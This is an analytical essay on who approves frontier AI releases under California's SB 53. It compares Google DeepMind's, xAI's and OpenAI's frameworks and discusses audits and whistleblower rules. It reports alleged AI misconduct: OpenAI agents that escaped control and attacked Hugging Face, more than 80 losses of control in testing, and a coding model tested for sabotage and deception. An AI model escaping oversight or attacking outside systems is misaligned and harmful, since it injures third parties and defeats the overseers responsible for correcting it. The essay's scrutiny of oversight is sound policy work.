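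Google used to be more specific. In version 2, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind listed three bodies that might approve its response when a model neared a critical level:

- the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council;
- the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council;
- the Google Trust & Compliance Council.

The AGI Safety Council was also responsible for periodically reviewing how Google implemented the framework. Version 3.1 doesn't mention any of the three councils. They may still do the same work, but SB 53 would not require Google to tell the public if it replaced them.

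The older version didn't commit Google to using any particular council, since it introduced them with "such as" and joined them with "and/or". The list applied to response plans, while the release itself required approval only from "the appropriate corporate governance body", which is nearly as vague as the current wording.

The approval rule is stronger in other respects. Version 2 required approval for general public releases, while version 3.1 covers external releases more broadly. It also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, if a model reaches one of the levels for AI research or misalignment. The internal coverage matters because SB 53 also applies to extensive internal use. frontierrisk considered the update an improvement overall, mainly because Google now tracks some risks earlier and sets a higher security standard.

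A model still does not need full approval in two cases. First, if Google finds that the model has reached none of the levels, it treats the risk as acceptable, and the framework requires no separate decision by the governance function. Whoever interprets the test results can therefore determine whether the function gets involved. Second, Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, but the governance function must still accept the risk.

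The function has a lot of discretion when it does decide. Google lets it consider how capable competitors' models are and how well those companies protect them, explaining that Google's own release may add little risk if similar models have few safeguards. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must vote when Anthropic relies on much the same argument, but Google requires no additional approval.

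Google reviews at least once a year whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the results and the updated text. The check on adherence is valuable, and Google promises to do it sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think adherence has been materially undermined. But Google doesn't specify whether the governance bodies must approve an update or only review it, or whether the people who approve releases also sit on them.

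It is unclear whether Google relies on version 3.1 for SB 53 or has a separate legal document. The only reference to the law in version 3.1 is a footnote link to Anthropic's compliance announcement. But Google DeepMind presents version 3.1 on its website as its framework for frontier safety, so it is a reasonable starting point for a reader who wants to hold Google to its SB 53 commitments.

### xAI's risk owners

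xAI replaced its December 2025 framework with a new version that took effect on 30 June 2026. The company had never named an approver, and the new version has even less about who is responsible for what.

In December, xAI (2025) promised to designate "risk owners", who would mitigate particular risks, watch for critical incidents and carry out periodic audits to make sure the company implemented the framework. In June, xAI (2026) kept the first two duties but dropped the audits. It also moved the description of risk owners from the framework's governance section to its incident reporting section.

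| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of risk owners | Mitigate risks, monitor for incidents, audit implementation | Mitigate risks, monitor for incidents |
| Numerical limits for release | Two | None |
| Statement about SB 53 | Claims compliance | None |
| Named approver of releases | None | None |

xAI has never published the risk owners' titles, their number or their seniority. A risk owner might be a senior executive with the power to delay a launch or an engineer who watches a dashboard. The role resembles risk ownership under the EU Code, but neither version gives these people authority over a release.

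xAI now promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" instead of the audits, but it doesn't specify who conducts them. People who audit their own work have a reason to overlook its faults, so a separate auditor would have been an improvement. The change may have made the checks more independent, or it may have removed the only people with a clear duty to carry them out.

xAI's governance section now consists of two sentences that match, almost word for word, two that OpenAI had published a month earlier. There is nothing wrong with sharing legal language, but readers can't learn much about how either company works from wording that fits both. Unlike xAI, OpenAI then names the responsible company and refers to Appendix B.

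Fixed limits on model behavior would have made releases easier to check, even without a named approver. The December framework had two such limits. A model had to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to stay below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The MASK limit was very lenient, but an outsider could still have compared it with a published score.

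xAI removed both limits in June. It now reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the document doesn't set out any tiers. The "final decision" on whether a model has reached a threshold also reflects an overall judgment of the evidence, and xAI doesn't identify who makes that judgment. The Future of Life Institute's complaint about unclear decision authority applies to xAI with particular force.

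The new text is stricter in one way. In December, xAI allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. It now commits to proceeding with a model's development, release or use only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. But the same unnamed people decide what "acceptable" means, so the commitment may not constrain them much.

xAI doesn't identify who approves changes to the framework either. It promises to review the document periodically and expects significant changes as its models improve. The June version has no changelog, so readers have to compare the two texts themselves to discover that the audits and the numerical limits are gone.

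## Who checks the people who sign

SB 53 lets companies choose who signs off, so any check on those people has to come from regulators, outside reviewers, staff or auditors. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and the dispute shows how hard it is to assess a company's approval from public documents.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan reported that the framework calls for safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog, argued that the rating triggered this commitment and said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

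OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a review by the Safety Advisory Group that mainly covered the risk of hackers misusing the model. Staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report on that risk, and the group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized it. The complaint was about a different danger, the model itself misbehaving, including while OpenAI's own staff used it.

OpenAI added a note about that danger to the card, saying it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous and could seem to require safeguards whenever the company used a High-cyber model internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, so in its view the commitment didn't apply.

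The outcome of the case probably depends on which reading applies, because OpenAI nearly conceded that it would fail the stricter one. It was monitoring internal use only after the fact, and wrote that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks."

OpenAI's reading isn't easy to verify either. The company had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute benchmarks and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Some results in the same card suggest more autonomy. OpenAI thought the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. These results don't prove that the model had the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't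 tell whether it did.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote on X that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project also made a procedural argument, which seems to me stronger, that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. SB 53 would have let the company amend its framework and publish a justification. Instead, OpenAI used the model's system card to explain what it had meant, and the model's release depended on that interpretation.

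In OpenAI's favor, the company itself disclosed the ambiguity on the day of the release. The evaluation group Apollo Research also found low rates of covert deception in the model, although the model was better at sabotage than any other Apollo had tested.

The card attributes the finding on safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, but the group only makes recommendations about a release. OpenAI didn't name the person who accepted the remaining risk.

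The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has announced no action on the complaint since. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

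### The lawsuit California did bring

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over a different matter, the July attack on Hugging Face, and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

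Bonta sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Pho (2026) had already reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the attack. Unfair competition law can apply to conduct that another statute prohibits, so SB 53 could still become part of the case.

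The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, although OpenAI's legal framework assigns responsibility for complying with SB 53 to another company, OpenAI OpCo LLC.

The case also shows a limit of release approval as a safeguard. According to the complaint, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some protections while it trains and tests such models. If so, the harm came before anyone had to decide whether to release the models publicly. The state alleges that OpenAI missed signs of its agents' escape and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

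Even a subpoena may not reveal who decided what. The California Department of Justice says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. It alleges that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the office, and that the state's lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified.

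### What outside graders can see

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey, which xAI did not return. The reviewers graded against absolute standards and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

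Two of the six areas are relevant to sign-off:

| Company | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

Neither column grades companies on who approves releases. The safety-framework grade combines four indicators, on how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, so good threat modeling could make up for a vague approval process. In the other column, three of the four indicators cover whistleblowing and the fourth covers company structure.

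The index's most direct evidence on sign-off is its written finding that the frameworks "sometimes lack" clear decision authority, as well as numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. The word "sometimes" leaves unclear how common the problem is.

A bigger limitation is that the Future of Life Institute didn't grade xAI or OpenAI on their SB 53 frameworks. xAI's D is for a policy from August 2025, which the company has since replaced twice, although xAI had published its SB 53 framework that December. OpenAI's C+ is for its Preparedness Framework. That choice is understandable, because OpenAI's SB 53 framework came out only six days before the evidence deadline. But the Preparedness Framework is much clearer about who decides, so the C+ may be too generous as a grade for OpenAI's SB 53 framework.

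The index is useful as informed criticism, but it isn't an audit. The reviewers couldn't demand internal records, and at least one had ties to a dispute with one of the companies. That reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly challenged OpenAI's account of the Codex release.

### What staff can report

Employees can see evidence that never reaches a system card. According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel where employees can anonymously report perceived catastrophic risks and failures to comply with the Act's disclosure requirements. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and brief its officers and directors quarterly.

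If an OpenAI safety researcher had believed in February that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the missing safeguards and had reported this through the channel, the report would have had to reach the company's directors by about May, even if the chief executive disagreed with it. Directors with the power to reverse a release would then have known to ask about the safeguards.

But three months is a long time for a model already in use. The chief executive, as an officer, would normally receive the same report. The law's exclusion for accused officers might not apply if a researcher described a missing safeguard without accusing anyone, even though the report would in effect be about the chief executive's own decision.

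The more common criticism is that the law protects too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' concern that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Because the protection covers only safety staff, a product engineer who learns that managers skipped a test before a launch may not qualify, and a contractor probably wouldn't. This gap is serious because people outside the safety team may be the first to see commercial pressure on a release.

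People who qualify for the law's whistleblower protections can recover their legal fees if they sue over retaliation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A company can open its internal reporting channel to more people than the law requires, but those protections don't automatically cover the additional people.

### Audits and verifiers

An auditor could ask for the records that were missing from the Codex dispute, such as the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the final approval. California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53 before passing it, but several later measures would bring them back in some form.

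| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Annual audit |
| California SB 813 | Signed | Framework for independent verification organizations |
| California AB 1405 | Signed | State registry and standards for AI auditors |
| California's November recommendations | Proposals | Mandatory independent testing and state shutdown powers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Annual audit, plus ongoing verification of the largest developers |

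None of the five appears to require a company to name the person responsible for a release or for compliance. Illinois's law is the closest to SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws, which also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The annual audit checks whether a company did what it promised, but that doesn't mean the company has to name a decision-maker. If a framework requires only that "leadership" accept the risk, an auditor can confirm that some leader did.

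SB 813 sets up a framework for organizations that can assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes California as the third state with a law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia. Neither law appears to require AI developers to hire a recognized assessor or auditor.

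The state's November report would create that obligation. An executive order from Governor Newsom had asked four outside experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, and told agencies to put SB 813 and AB 1405 into effect faster. On 18 November the state published the results. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists these proposals:

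- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

Companies don't yet have to follow these recommendations. Testing during training would address the weakness that the Hugging Face case exposed, since outsiders would examine models long before release. If the state had the shutdown power, officials would need to know who inside a company can carry out an emergency order, so it would also be useful to name a responsible person. The announced proposals don't require companies to name one.

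The FRONTIER Act would go further in checking the decision itself. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, large frontier developers would undergo an annual compliance audit and publish a redacted version of the audit. Companies that, over a 36-month period, have revenue above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development would also have to retain a licensed independent verifier.

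The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether a company's safeguards and governance reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. OpenAI's chief executive and Anthropic's two approvers now make a similar judgment. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model.

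A company would still hire its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The bill tries to limit this problem through federal licensing and a yearly government report on verifiers' independence from the industry.

The summary doesn't mention a named responsible officer. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, and those could include naming whoever approves a release.

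The bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic AI risk, so California might be unable to adopt much of its November report. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and SB 315. Barmann noted that Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November, despite support for one from OpenAI and Anthropic.

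### How much to leave to the companies

In late September, leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies then began adopting a safety framework Trump had laid out.

The best argument for flexibility, which doesn't depend on trusting executives, comes from the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote. AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in policies that don't work, while waiting could leave the public exposed. Trusting companies while verifying their claims is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so readers may want to discount its confidence in companies a little.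 But the report also argues that California needs to go beyond SB 53 and develop stronger ways to evaluate AI systems.

Flexibility is particularly useful for governance because companies reorganize often, and a law that required fixed safety posts could soon be out of date. Such a law might also encourage a company to appoint an officer who takes the blame while the chief executive keeps the power.

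The case for mandates is that companies now write the rules, interpret them and decide whether they have complied. OpenAI did all three in the Codex dispute. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

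The argument for flexibility is much weaker against a rule that a company must record who approved each release and show that record to an auditor, because the company could still choose its tests, its thresholds and the approver. The rule would not have settled what OpenAI's framework meant in February, but an auditor could at least have asked the person who accepted the risk which interpretation they had relied on.
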